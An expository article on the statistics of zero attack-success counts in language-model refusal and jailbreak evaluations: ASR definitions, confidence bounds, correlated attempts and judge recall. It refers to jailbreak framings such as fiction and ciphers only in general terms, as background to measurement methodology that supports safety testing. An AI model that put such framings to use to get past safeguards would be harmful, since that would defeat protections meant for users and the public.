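# Interpreting Zero Attack Success in AI Refusal Evaluations

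## How a refusal evaluation produces a zero

A refusal evaluation tests whether a language model declines to help with harmful tasks. Developers train their models to refuse requests for things like weapon designs or fraud scripts, and many add filters that check the model's inputs and outputs. These safeguards respond to wording as well as substance, so a model may refuse a plain request but answer it when a user presents it as a scene in a novel, a technique called a jailbreak. Testers therefore put each harmful request to the model in many wordings, several times over, and count how often it complies. They usually report the count separately for each type of harm, and occasionally the count for one type is zero.

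That zero is harder to interpret than a small positive number. If the count is three, readers can examine those three responses and argue about whether they should count. A zero leaves only failed attacks to examine, and an attack can fail for reasons that have little to do with how safe the model is.

### From a request to a count

The *target* of the evaluation is the model together with any filters around it. A *request* is one harmful task, such as writing a phishing email, considered apart from how it is presented. A *harm category* is a group of requests that aim at the same kind of harm. A *framing* is a way of presenting a request, such as fiction, research or role-play, without changing its harmful goal. An *attempt* is one framed request sent to the target and the one response it gets. A *judge*, which may be a person, a trained classifier or a second language model, decides whether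 that response counts as a success for the attacker.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write this chain in symbols in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. A transformation τ turns a request P into the framed text τ(P). The target L returns a response, L(τ(P)). The judge J compares the response with the original request and returns 1 for a success and 0 for anything else. An *attack success rate* (ASR) summarizes these ones and zeros in a way the tester chooses.

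In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 plain requests, 24 for each of eleven harm categories, to eight models. This gave them a *baseline rate*, the rate of harmful compliance without any jailbreak framing. Then they rewrote the same requests with known jailbreaks and sent them again. Any framing can be applied to a request from any category, so the results form a grid of harm categories and framings.

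The judge is an ensemble of language models. It first checks for a refusal, then decodes the response if it is in a cipher or another unusual format. Finally, it scores the response from 0 to 2 on whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable, and again from 0 to 2 on whether it gives the user practical help. In nine of the eleven categories, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation. For privacy and sexual content, only the score for practical help matters. A response that offers general background on a weapon and scores 1 on both scales is therefore not counted, so an evaluation can report zero successes even when many of the responses were not refusals.

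Testers repeat attempts because a language model normally picks each next word by weighted chance, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and an answer the next. They then have to choose how to combine the repeated results into a final figure, and that choice can change the figure substantially.

### Three rates from the same responses

Suppose a tester sends four requests to a target five times each, and the judge marks the successes like this:

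| | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Attempt 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | – | success | success | – | success |
| Request 2 | – | – | – | success | – |
| Request 3 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Request 4 | – | – | – | – | – |

Four of the twenty attempts succeeded, so the ASR per attempt is 20%. Two of the four requests had at least one success, so the ASR per request is 50%. *ASR@N* is the share of requests with at least one success in N attempts. Only Request 1 succeeded within the first two attempts, so ASR@2 is 25%. No request succeeded on the first attempt, so ASR@1 is zero. A tester who stopped after one attempt per request would have reported an ASR of zero for a target that complies with half of the requests within five attempts.

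The rate per request is ASR@N with N set to the full number of attempts on each request, here five, and it means little without that number. When the attempts are plain repeats, their order is arbitrary, so it is better to average over every possible choice of N attempts than to use the first N. Five attempts contain ten possible pairs. For Request 1, nine of those pairs include a success, and for Request 2, four do, so ASR@2 averaged across all the requests is 32.5%. The same method gives an ASR@1 of 20%, which equals the rate per attempt.

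Published papers use "attack success rate" (ASR) for different quantities. Maple and colleagues define it as the number of violating responses divided by all responses under attack, which is a rate per attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues call the name misleading because the figure normally gives the share of goals that attackers met, not the share of attacks that worked. They call ASR@N "Top 1 of K" and note that no standard naming exists. One paper they discuss uses "Top-1" for the share of requests for which at least one jailbreak works, while another uses it for the success rate of the single best jailbreak across all requests. A tester can raise the reported ASR by switching from a strict summary to a lenient one, without any change in the target.

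### Two categories, one of them at zero

In a hypothetical evaluation with two harm categories, the tester writes 40 requests for each category, puts each request in 10 framings, and makes 5 attempts per framing. That comes to 50 attempts per request and 2,000 per category.

| | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Successes | 0 | 60 |
| Requests with at least one success | 0 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
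| ASR per attempt | 0% | 3% |
| ASR per request (ASR@50) | 0% | 15% |

Category B's overall success rate is 3%, but all 60 successes came from six of its 40 requests. Those six were attempted 300 times in total, for a success rate of 20%. The other 34 were attempted 1,700 times without a success, the same result as in Category A.

For Category A, the attack success rate is zero whether it is calculated per attempt, per request, or as ASR@N for any N up to 50. The choice of rate still affects how strong the evidence appears, since zero successes in 2,000 attempts sounds much more impressive than zero in 40 requests. How well each count supports a confidence bound on the true rate depends on how much the 50 attempts on one request repeat each other.

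At least six explanations would fit Category A's result, and several of them can hold at once.

1. The true rate is low but above zero. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, and attempts are independent, 2,000 of them will come up empty about four times in five.
2. The attempts were too few or too alike. Five repeats of the same text may tell the tester little more than one would, and 40 requests that are all variants of a single task leave most of the category untouched.
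3. The framings were weak. The developer may already have trained the target against all ten, while an attacker who adjusts each attempt in the light of the last response would find an eleventh that works.
4. The judge missed successes. Some responses did contain harmful help, and the judge passed over it, perhaps because the response opened with a disclaimer.
5. The target did not understand the framed request, or lacked the knowledge to answer it. It then produced something harmless without refusing anything.
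6. The target has a barrier that holds under any framing.

Maple and colleagues offer an overlapping list of explanations for a related puzzle, in which a model gives fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. They suggest that the model may have failed to decode or follow the rewritten request, that the judge may have failed to read a disguised response, or that the model may have detected the jailbreak itself. A model that refuses anything it detects as a jailbreak, regardless of the underlying request, could score zero throughout Category A and still be vulnerable to a framing that looks less like a jailbreak.

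A casual reader is likely to take "0%" in a safety table to mean that the model has a barrier that holds under any framing. That is only one of six possible explanations, and the count alone gives no reason to prefer it over the other five.

### Sampling zeros and structural zeros

Statisticians ran into the same difficulty with contingency tables, which count observations by two or more characteristics at once. *Three Centuries of Categorical Data Analysis* (Fienberg and Rinaldo, 2007) reports that empty cells were hardly an issue in the 1950s, because statisticians were usually advised to have at least five observations in every cell. That changed with the National Halothane Study, a large American investigation of an anaesthetic and deaths after surgery. Despite the large sample, the analysts' tables had so many cells that many were empty, especially in the counts of deaths. Much like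 that study, a refusal evaluation counts a rare, bad outcome across many combinations of request and framing.

By 1975, the reason a cell was empty mattered enough for *Discrete Multivariate Analysis* (Bishop, Fienberg and Holland, 1975) to give incomplete tables their own chapter. *Incomplete Tables, Separability and Collapsibility* (Andersen, 1990) uses the expected count to distinguish two kinds of zero. A cell has a random zero, also called a sampling zero, if its observed count is zero but its expected count is positive. It has a structural zero if its expected count is also zero. *36-720* (Junker, 2007), lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, explains that if the sample keeps growing, a cell with a sampling zero will eventually have a nonzero count. *Fixed and Random Zeroes*, a course page from the same university, gives the example of a table row for baseball players who have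 hit a home run that season, which will probably be empty on the first day but not by the end of the season. An example of a structural zero, from *Using saturated count models for user-friendly synthesis of categorical data* (2021), is the cell for three-year-olds attending secondary school, which stays empty however many children the survey reaches.

A sampling zero can easily arise in Category B. If the tester could run only 10 of the category's 40 requests and drew them at random, about 15% of draws would include none of the six vulnerable requests. The tester would then report 500 attempts on Category B without one success.

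The distinction needs adjusting for language models. Andersen's structural zero is one that the analyst knows about beforehand, without having to survey the schools to find out about the three-year-olds. The tester has no such prior knowledge about Category A. In a refusal evaluation, a structural zero is a hypothesis that some property of the target produces the zero and would keep producing it under framings nobody has tried. The tester has to support that hypothesis with something other than the zero itself, and can easily skip this step without noticing. For example, Fienberg and Rinaldo quote the manual of SAS, a widely used statistics package in which one procedure ordinarily treats every zero as structural unless the user instructs it otherwise.

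The true rate also depends on which attempts it covers. If Category A's ten framings would never work, however often they were repeated, but an eleventh would, the true rate is exactly zero over the ten framings and above zero over everything a determined attacker might try. *Testing the fit of relational models* (2016) allows for cases like this in ordinary tables by adding cells that are empty only in the particular population the data came from. Chouldechova and colleagues would have the tester decide in advance which attempts count by writing a threat model, which states what counts as success, which requests are in scope, and what means the attacker has. If the attacker is free to invent framings, the zero from ten weak ones is a sampling zero, but Junker's remedy of a larger sample won't help if the extra attempts use the same ten framings.

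A failure of understanding produces a different kind of zero from a failure of knowledge. A target that cannot follow a request written in cipher may follow it in another framing, so the zero is again a sampling zero. If the target never learned the relevant chemistry, no framing will elicit it, so the zero is structural and not due to the safeguards.

A judge that misses successes fits neither description, since the fault lies outside the target. Junker describes a similar case, noting that the method of observation can force a cell to be empty, as can the nature of the things under study. In his example of counting animals by capture and recapture, researchers catch 11 animals on both of two tries, 34 on the first try only and 43 on the second only. The cell for animals that escaped both times is blank because researchers can't record animals they never caught. If the two tries are independent,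 the best estimate for that cell is 34 × 43 / 11, or about 133 animals, which is more than the other cells combined. Junker would put a dash there instead of a zero, since the observation is missing. A judge that cannot recognise a certain kind of harmful response leaves a similar gap, and Category A's 0 out of 2,000 might contain one.

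## What zero successes says about the true rate

If the judge caught every success, a zero limits how high the true success rate can be, because a high rate would almost certainly have produced at least one. The limit depends on how many attempts the tester made and how much they repeat each other. All 2,000 attempts on Category A failed, and the upper bound can be 0.15% or 26%, depending on what counts as a separate observation.

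### The exact bound and the rule of three

Say that every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely an unbroken run of failures becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of such a run falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

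For zero successes in 2,000 attempts, the 95% upper bound is about 0.15%. If Category A's true rate were 0.15%, about one evaluation in twenty would find no successes, and fewer would at any higher rate. The 95% describes how often the method gives a bound at or above the true rate. It is not the probability that the true rate is below 0.15%. Calculating that probability requires assumptions about how plausible each rate was before the test.

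Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n, which is easy to calculate mentally. This approximation is called the "rule of three". Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, trace it to the early 1980s, and in particular to a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

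Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example is a contrast agent, which radiologists give to patients before a scan. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new agent has one. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the new agent's risk at 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. The old agent would also cause no serious reactions in 167 patients 78% of the time, so the new agent's record is very weak evidence about which one is safer. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advise surgeons to apply the same rule whenever they read of a zero complication rate in more than 30 patients.

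| Attempts, all failed | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.150% | 0.150% |
| 10,000 | 0.0300% | 0.0300% |

The approximation slightly overestimates the bound, but it is accurate enough for most purposes from about 100 attempts. The first row applies to the MLCommons benchmark, which has 24 plain requests per harm category. If a model answered each of them once without a violation, its true violation rate in that category could still be nearly 12%. The bound shrinks slowly as attempts increase, so a tester needs about 30,000 independent attempts without a success to claim a rate below one in 10,000.

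### Error bars that vanish at zero

The textbook 95% interval for a proportion is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate over n attempts. When p̂ is zero, the interval is [0, 0], whether there were five attempts or five million. This happens because the formula uses the observed results to estimate how much results vary, and when every attempt fails, that estimate is zero.

The bootstrap has the same defect. It draws new samples from the observed results, with replacement, computes the rate in each, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of those rates. Every sample drawn from 2,000 zeros is also 2,000 zeros, so the interval is [0, 0]. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact upper bound of 3.6% for each of two results with no successes in 100 requests, where a bootstrap could only have returned [0.0, 0.0]. This bound is higher than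 the 2.95% in the table because it is the upper end of a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% error at each end and so uses 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

*Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) points out that the common approximate methods don't work for medical trials with no adverse events, and that such trials often report no interval at all. For language models, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the textbook interval, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. They used simulated evaluations where they knew the true rate. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also fell short of 95%. They recommend using the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval instead, both of which give sensible answers at zero.

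### Wilson and Bayesian bounds

The Wilson interval contains every rate p for which the observed rate lies within z standard errors of p, where the standard error is calculated from p instead of the observed rate. With zero successes in n attempts, the upper limit is z²/(n + z²), and a one-sided 95% bound uses z = 1.645.

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each rate was before the test. The usual choice for a proportion is a beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), which works roughly as if the tester had already seen *a* successes and *b* failures. After *n* further failures it becomes Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*), and the upper bound is the rate with 95% of this new distribution below it. Under a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), all rates from 0 to 100% are equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is a standard alternative that puts more weight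 on rates near 0 and near 100%.

| Attempts, all failed | Exact | Wilson | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% | 10.1% | 11.3% | 7.6% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 2.63% | 2.92% | 1.90% |
| 2,000 | 0.150% | 0.135% | 0.150% | 0.096% |
| 10,000 | 0.0300% | 0.0270% | 0.0300% | 0.0192% |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson method to the exact method, which tends to give wider intervals than necessary. But their main simulation draws true rates evenly from 0 to 100%, while refusal evaluations mostly deal with rates near zero, where the one-sided Wilson bound is a little too low. For zero successes in 100 attempts, the bound is 2.63%, but a true rate just above that would produce no successes 6.9% of the time, more than the 5% the bound allows. With zero successes, the exact bound is just as easy to compute and keeps that chance to at most 5%.

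The uniform prior gives almost the same answer as the exact method. Its bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), the exact formula with one extra attempt. The Jeffreys bound is about a third lower in every row. More data does not close this gap, because failures add only to b and leave a at the value the tester chose. Winkler and colleagues show that the bound shrinks towards zero as a does, whatever the sample size. They conclude that priors statisticians call "noninformative" are informative in this situation.

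An informative prior moves the result much further. For the contrast agent, Winkler and colleagues assume a prior mean equal to the old agent's risk and a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. They calculate that this prior is equivalent to evidence from only 28 patients. After the 167 patients without a reaction, the upper bound is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the 1.8% from the rule of three. They recommend such priors because they think analysts should use everything they know. Radiologists have a long record of how often contrast agents cause reactions, but a tester has no such record for a new model facing new framings, and a prior that assumes a low rate will produce a low estimate.

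The prior matters even more when the question is whether Category A has a barrier that makes its rate exactly zero. Suppose a tester starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of such a barrier. If the alternative is a uniform prior over rates, 2,000 failures raise that chance to 99.95%. If the alternative is a rate of one in 10,000, they raise it only to 55%. The uniform prior gives most of its weight to rates such as 20% or 60%, which the first few dozen failures already make untenable. Ruling out those rates raises the probability of a barrier, even though 2,000 failures are almost no evidence against very low rates.

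An upper bound can also mislead when it is used in a further calculation. Winkler and colleagues took up the subject after the newborn daughter of one of them became the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, following about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three for the false-positive rate, they calculated a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. The chance was 5.3% using the average rate under a prior they had formed with medical experts, and 100% using a false-positive rate of zero. The upper bound, though meant to be cautious, had made the disorder look less likely than it was. In Category A, the forecast number of successes in the next 10,000 attempts is 15 using the upper bound, 5 using the average under a uniform prior, 2.5 using the average under the Jeffreys prior, and 0 using the observed rate.

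### Attempts that succeed or fail together

All of these methods treat the attempts as independent, but Category A's attempts are not. They consist of 40 requests, each tried 5 times in each of 10 framings. A target that refuses a request in one framing is more likely to refuse it in another. Category B's successes all came from six of its requests, which would be almost impossible if its attempts were independent.

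Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. They measure the similarity with the *intraclass correlation*, ρ, which is the correlation between two results from the same group. At ρ = 0 the results are independent, and at ρ = 1 they always agree. When a group has m results, each with variance σ², the variance of their average is

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

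The 1 in the brackets comes from each result's own variance, and (m − 1)ρ comes from its correlation with the other m − 1 results in the group. The expression in brackets is called the *design effect*. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent attempts that would provide about as much information.

Category A has m = 50 attempts per request. With ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 2,000 attempts are equivalent to about 127 independent ones. The exact formula with n = 127 gives an upper bound of 2.3%, fifteen times the bound under independence.

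Corrections of this size occur in real evaluations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) introduced clustered standard errors to the evaluation of language models. The method starts with the ordinary variance of the average score and adds the product of the deviations from that average for each pair of questions in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,030 independent questions. Miller also warns against treating repeated answers to the same question as separate questions. Software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) now automates these corrections.

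Clustered standard errors don't help when no attack succeeds. If all the scores are zero, every deviation from the average is zero, and so is the clustered standard error. The tester has to use the effective sample size in the exact formula instead.

That method is approximate because the design effect describes the variance of the results, while the upper bound depends on the chance of seeing no successes. Two patterns with the same ρ can differ in that chance. If about 7% of requests succeed 32% of the time and the rest never do, ρ is 0.3 and the upper bound is 2.3%, in line with the approximation. If vulnerability varies smoothly across requests, following a beta distribution with the same ρ, the bound is only about 1%, because weakly vulnerable requests would probably have produced at least one success over 50 attempts each. Category B looks more like the first pattern, so 2.3% is a reasonable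 cautious figure.

Under the formula, adding requests lowers Category A's bound more than adding attempts per request. Doubling the attempts on the same 40 requests barely lowers the bound, and even unlimited attempts would only bring it down to 2.2%. Doubling the number of requests, with 50 attempts on each, would bring it down to 1.2%. If the tester had spread the original 2,000 attempts over 400 requests, with five attempts on each, the bound would have been 0.33%.

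### What each bound covers

A cautious tester can go further and treat each request, or each framing, as a single observation. The same result of zero successes then supports four bounds, each on a different quantity.

| Treatment of Category A | Effective n | Upper bound | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts independent | 2,000 | 0.15% | ASR per attempt on these same 400 prompts |
| Attempts on one request correlated, ρ = 0.3 | 127 | 2.3% | ASR per attempt on all requests of this kind, in the same ten framings |
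| One observation per request | 40 | 7.2% | Share of such requests with a success in 50 attempts (ASR@50), in the same ten framings |
| One observation per framing | 10 | 26% | Share of framings of this kind with a success in 200 attempts on these 40 requests |

The 0.15% upper bound is correct for the average success rate across the 400 combinations of request and framing that were tested. With those prompts fixed, the only randomness is in how the target samples its responses, and separate samples are independent. The bound holds even if success rates differ between prompts, because for a given average rate, unequal rates make zero successes less likely. However, it does not cover prompts that the tester did not write, which readers of a safety report will want to know about.

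To generalize to other requests, the tester has to assume that the 40 are a random sample of some larger set. Miller makes the same assumption when he treats the questions in an evaluation as drawn from an unseen "super-population". Under that assumption, the tester can calculate the 7.2% bound without a value for ρ, because each request counts once however closely its attempts agree. The 7.2% is also an upper bound on the success rate per attempt, which can't exceed the share of requests that succeed at least once. Avoiding an assumption about ρ makes the bound three times as high as it is at ρ = 0.3. The 7.2% applies to 50 attempts per request, and an attacker who makes 5,000 attempts per request may succeed on a larger share of requests.

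The 2.3% upper bound does not account for the fact that attempts in the same framing can also succeed or fail together, even when the requests differ. Because each attempt in Category A shares its framing with 195 attempts on other requests, even a correlation of 0.1 between them would raise the design effect from 15.7 to 35.2 and the upper bound from 2.3% to 5.1%.

### Borrowing a value for ρ

The tester can't use category A's results to check whether 0.3 is a reasonable value for ρ. The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the total variance that is between requests. In a category with no successes, both variances are zero, so the estimate is 0/0. The tester has to take ρ from results that include some successes.

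Category B is the obvious source for an estimate of ρ. If 10 of the 50 attempts on each of its six vulnerable requests succeeded, the standard estimate of ρ is 0.16, which gives a bound of 1.3% for Category A. This estimate is based on only six vulnerable requests, and using it for Category A assumes that any weaknesses there are as concentrated as those in Category B.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested how well borrowing works on two capability benchmarks. GSM-Symbolic turns each of its school maths templates into many variants. For the model Qiu tested, ρ between variants of a template was 0.74, so a new variant added little information. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 10 templates instead of 100, the standard deviation of the score rose from 2.7 to 9.2 percentage points. Pilot studies, each on 15 other questions, predicted this kind of increase well.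 Their median prediction was a factor of 3.49, compared with a measured 3.52, although individual pilots were off by up to 16%. On SWE-bench Verified, which takes its programming tasks from 12 software repositories, the typical ρ between tasks from the same repository was only 0.037.

Those two values give very different bounds for Category A:

| ρ | Where it comes from | Effective n | Upper bound |
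|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent attempts | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 0.037 | SWE-bench Verified | 711 | 0.42% |
| 0.16 | Category B | 226 | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | Assumed above | 127 | 2.3% |
| 0.74 | GSM-Symbolic | 54 | 5.4% |
| 1 | Attempts on one request always agree | 40 | 7.2% |

Qiu's successful predictions used pilot data from closely related settings. On GSM-Symbolic, the pilot used the same model on similar questions. On SWE-bench, it used earlier systems on the same tasks, and the prediction was good for a typical new system but not for each one, since ρ ranged from about 0.007 to 0.073 between systems. Qiu stresses that ρ is specific to a model and a benchmark, and that neither test shows that one model's value can be used for another. Using one harm category's ρ for another is yet another kind of transfer, and a category with no successes may well have a different ρ from the others.

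Qiu widened ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect, which brought their coverage close to 95% for the success rate per attempt. But for the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, the widened intervals contained the true value only 76% to 85% of the time when the problems came from few templates. For a similar figure such as ASR@50, counting each request once is therefore safer than adjusting with a borrowed ρ.

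Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian model instead of choosing a single ρ. The model has a uniform prior on the overall success rate and a second prior on how much the groups differ. In their simulations it was the only method whose intervals had the right coverage for grouped questions, but they generated the data from the same model, which favours it. With requests as the groups, the model gives an upper bound of about 4% for Category A. This bound depends heavily on the second prior, which puts half its weight on values of ρ above 0.59, because data with no successes do little to correct that prior.

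### Framings chosen by hand

The 26% bound depends on the strongest of the four assumptions, that the ten framings are a random sample of those an attacker might use. Nobody has a list of all framings to sample from, so testers pick them by hand, often from published jailbreaks. Framings that became known because they broke other models are probably stronger than average, in which case 26% is too high. But if the developer has since trained the target against them, 26% may be too low. Using more hand-picked framings would lower the calculated bound without showing whether it is too high or too low.

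One remedy is to define a distribution of prompts and sample from it. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for this purpose. The tester describes the possible prompts as a graph, where the nodes might be questions or concepts and the links join related ones. The program then picks random parts of the graph and turns them into prompts. Because the prompts are independent draws from a stated distribution, the exact method applies. *Lumos* reports with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under one adversarial distribution.

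A zero from such a test would have a clear meaning, but only for the distribution the tester specified. An attacker doesn't choose framings at random and needs only one that works. If 1% of the framings in a distribution break the target, ten random draws will miss all of them about 90% of the time. Lowering the 95% upper bound on that share to 1% would take 299 random framings without a success. Even a share well below 1% could include a framing that an attacker finds and passes on to others.

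### Lower bounds from inside the model

Even when no sampled attack succeeds, a tester with access to the model's internals can sometimes show that the true rate is above zero. The samples alone can't show this. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the exact probability that the model will produce that response. If a tester finds a harmful response with a probability of one in a million, the true rate for that prompt is at least one in a million.

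Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use a search to compute a lower bound on the probability that a model responds harmfully to one fixed prompt. They treat all possible responses as a tree that branches at every token, and they explore the branches where the model's internal activations most resemble those of known harmful responses. Whenever they reach a harmful response, they add its probability to a running total. A poor search gives a smaller total, but the total can never exceed the true rate, so the bound holds with certainty rather than at some confidence level.

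In the two main experiments, ordinary sampling found no harmful responses. For Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the exact two-sided confidence interval for the rate of harmful responses ran from zero to about 5%. With the same budget of 1,000 generated tokens, the search proved a lower bound on that rate of up to 6 in 10 million, depending on the sampling settings. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the best lower bound was about 3 in 100 trillion, and under the least random settings the search also found no harmful responses.

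The comparison puts sampling at a disadvantage, because 1,000 tokens are enough for very few complete responses. The reported intervals imply about 12 sampled responses from Phi-4 and between 70 and 95 from Llama. A tester who collected 2,000 responses would get a much lower upper bound. Even so, at a rate of 6 in 10 million, those 2,000 responses would almost certainly include no successes, and the search shows that the zero for this prompt is a sampling zero.

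Unless the sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens or a filter blocks the response, a language model gives every possible response a probability above zero. Nazeri and colleagues also note that the probability of harm is rarely exactly zero. For a model without filters, a structural zero must therefore mean a rate too low to detect in any realistic number of attempts. A proven rate of 3 in 100 trillion is compatible with a structural zero in that sense.

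The method needs the model's token probabilities and activations, which outside testers of commercial models usually don't have. Each experiment covered one prompt and took about an hour on a high-end graphics processor. Extending the method to distributions of prompts is future work. The method also doesn't provide an upper bound, so in the Llama experiment the true rate could lie anywhere between the proven minimum and the 5% upper bound from sampling, which is about 80,000 times higher.

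The total also depends on a program that checks whether a partial response is already harmful. In the two main experiments, the program looked for three keywords and counted a response as harmful as soon as one appeared, even if the rest was wrong or useless. The lower bound is therefore certain only for responses that contain a keyword, and it doesn't measure how many of those would help someone do harm.

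## Whether the judge would have recorded a success

Category A's zero is the number of successes the judge recorded, which may differ from the number that occurred. If three of the 2,000 responses contained real help and the judge missed all three, the results would still show 0%. The upper bound of 0.15% assumes that the judge misses no successes. Many automated judges miss a substantial share of real successes, and a few miss nearly all of them.

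### Misses and false alarms

A judge makes a miss when it passes a harmful response as harmless, and raises a false alarm when it flags a harmless response as harmful. Let s be the share of real successes that the judge catches, also known as its recall, and let f be the share of harmless responses that it flags. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the rate at which a judge records successes when the true rate is p:

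s × p + f × (1 − p)

Only misses can create a false zero. If s is zero, no number of real successes will raise the count. False alarms can only raise it. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly count 39.5% of requests as successes if each request got 50 attempts, as in Category A. The chance that such a judge would flag none of 2,000 harmless responses is about two in a billion. Category A's judge must therefore raise very few false alarms on this kind of response, but a judge that never flags anything would also produce a zero.

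### The corrected bound

Suppose the judge raises no false alarms. It then records a success only when the target gives real help and the judge catches it, which happens with probability s × p. Using this in place of p in the earlier formula gives

(1 − s × p)^n = 0.05, so p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s, or about 3/(n × s)

The correction divides the old bound by s. Leaving out false alarms is cautious. They make a count of zero less likely, so including them would lower the bound.

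*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) measured s for four judges on 596 responses from the validation set of HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark of harmful requests. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao used the majority label. A classifier trained for this task caught 97.4% of the harmful responses. Three general-purpose chat models, prompted to answer yes or no, caught 64.8%, 17.4% and 5.9%. When these models flagged a response, they were right 81% to 94% of the time.

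For the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues compared their ensemble of judges with human labels on 859 responses. The ensemble passed 16.4% of violating responses as safe, which gives s = 0.836, and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. They had tuned it to keep misses low, which tends to increase false alarms.

| Judge | s | Upper bound for Category A |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 1 | 0.15% |
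| HarmBench classifier (Gao) | 0.974 | 0.15% |
| MLCommons ensemble | 0.836 | 0.18% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (Gao) | 0.648 | 0.23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Gao) | 0.174 | 0.86% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (Gao) | 0.059 | 2.5% |

These bounds assume independent attempts. When attempts on the same request were correlated at ρ = 0.3, the bound for a perfect judge was 2.3%. At s = 0.059, the bound rises to 40% if the judge catches either all of a request's successes or none of them. If the judge misses successes at random, it has several chances to catch one on a vulnerable request, so the bound is only about 5%.

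Gao recommends multiplying a reported ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. This removes false alarms from the rate but leaves a rate of zero unchanged. Gao notes that the adjustment does not correct for low recall.

### How far to trust a value of s

The lowest values in the table come from small models, which Gao compressed to run on a single graphics processor and prompted without any tuning. These values show what can happen with an unchecked judge, but they may not be typical of larger models. The best judge had an advantage because HarmBench's developers built the test set to validate that kind of classifier. On a different dataset, *JailMeter* (2026) found that HarmBench's evaluation method caught 80.8% of successes.

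The MLCommons figures may overstate the ensemble's accuracy, because Maple and colleagues used the same 859 responses to choose the ensemble. A single reviewer also labelled all but 40 of those responses. The two error rates can't both apply to the benchmark as a whole. With f = 0.379 and s = 0.836, the formula gives a recorded rate of at least 37.9% whatever the true rate is, yet the ensemble recorded violations in only 18.65% of responses under attack. The labelled responses were probably harder to judge than the benchmark's responses in general, so s could also be different for the benchmark.

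Small samples also make the judge's miss rate uncertain. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that GPT-4 missed 13.2% of successes in a set of 100 labelled responses. The published rates imply that it missed five of 38 harmful responses, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 26%. To be cautious, the tester should assume a miss rate of 26% (s = 0.74), which puts Category A's bound at 0.20%.

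A reported "false negative rate" may be the number of violations the judge missed divided by all responses, rather than by the number of violations. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) gives a rate of 9.6% from a human check of 270 responses and describes it as one missed violation in ten. But the 9.6% is the 26 violations the judge missed divided by all 270 responses. The reported precision implies that about 195 of the responses were violations, so the judge missed about 13% of violations. The two rates are close here because most of the responses were violations. If only ten of 1,000 responses were violations and the judge missed all ten, the same calculation would give a rate of 1%.

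Using a stronger model as the judge may not catch the harmful responses that the first judge missed. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), two annotators labelled 200 responses, including ten harmful ones that an automated judge had passed as safe with high confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, recent frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic, both caught the same one of the ten and missed the other nine. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on responses the original judge was unsure about, catching eight of nine harmful ones. Because the original judge had already missed all ten, this result doesn't measure a frontier model's overall recall, but it does suggest that different judges tend to miss the same kinds of responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found the same problem in groups of judges, which sometimes agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong by human standards.

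### Misses that concentrate in one place

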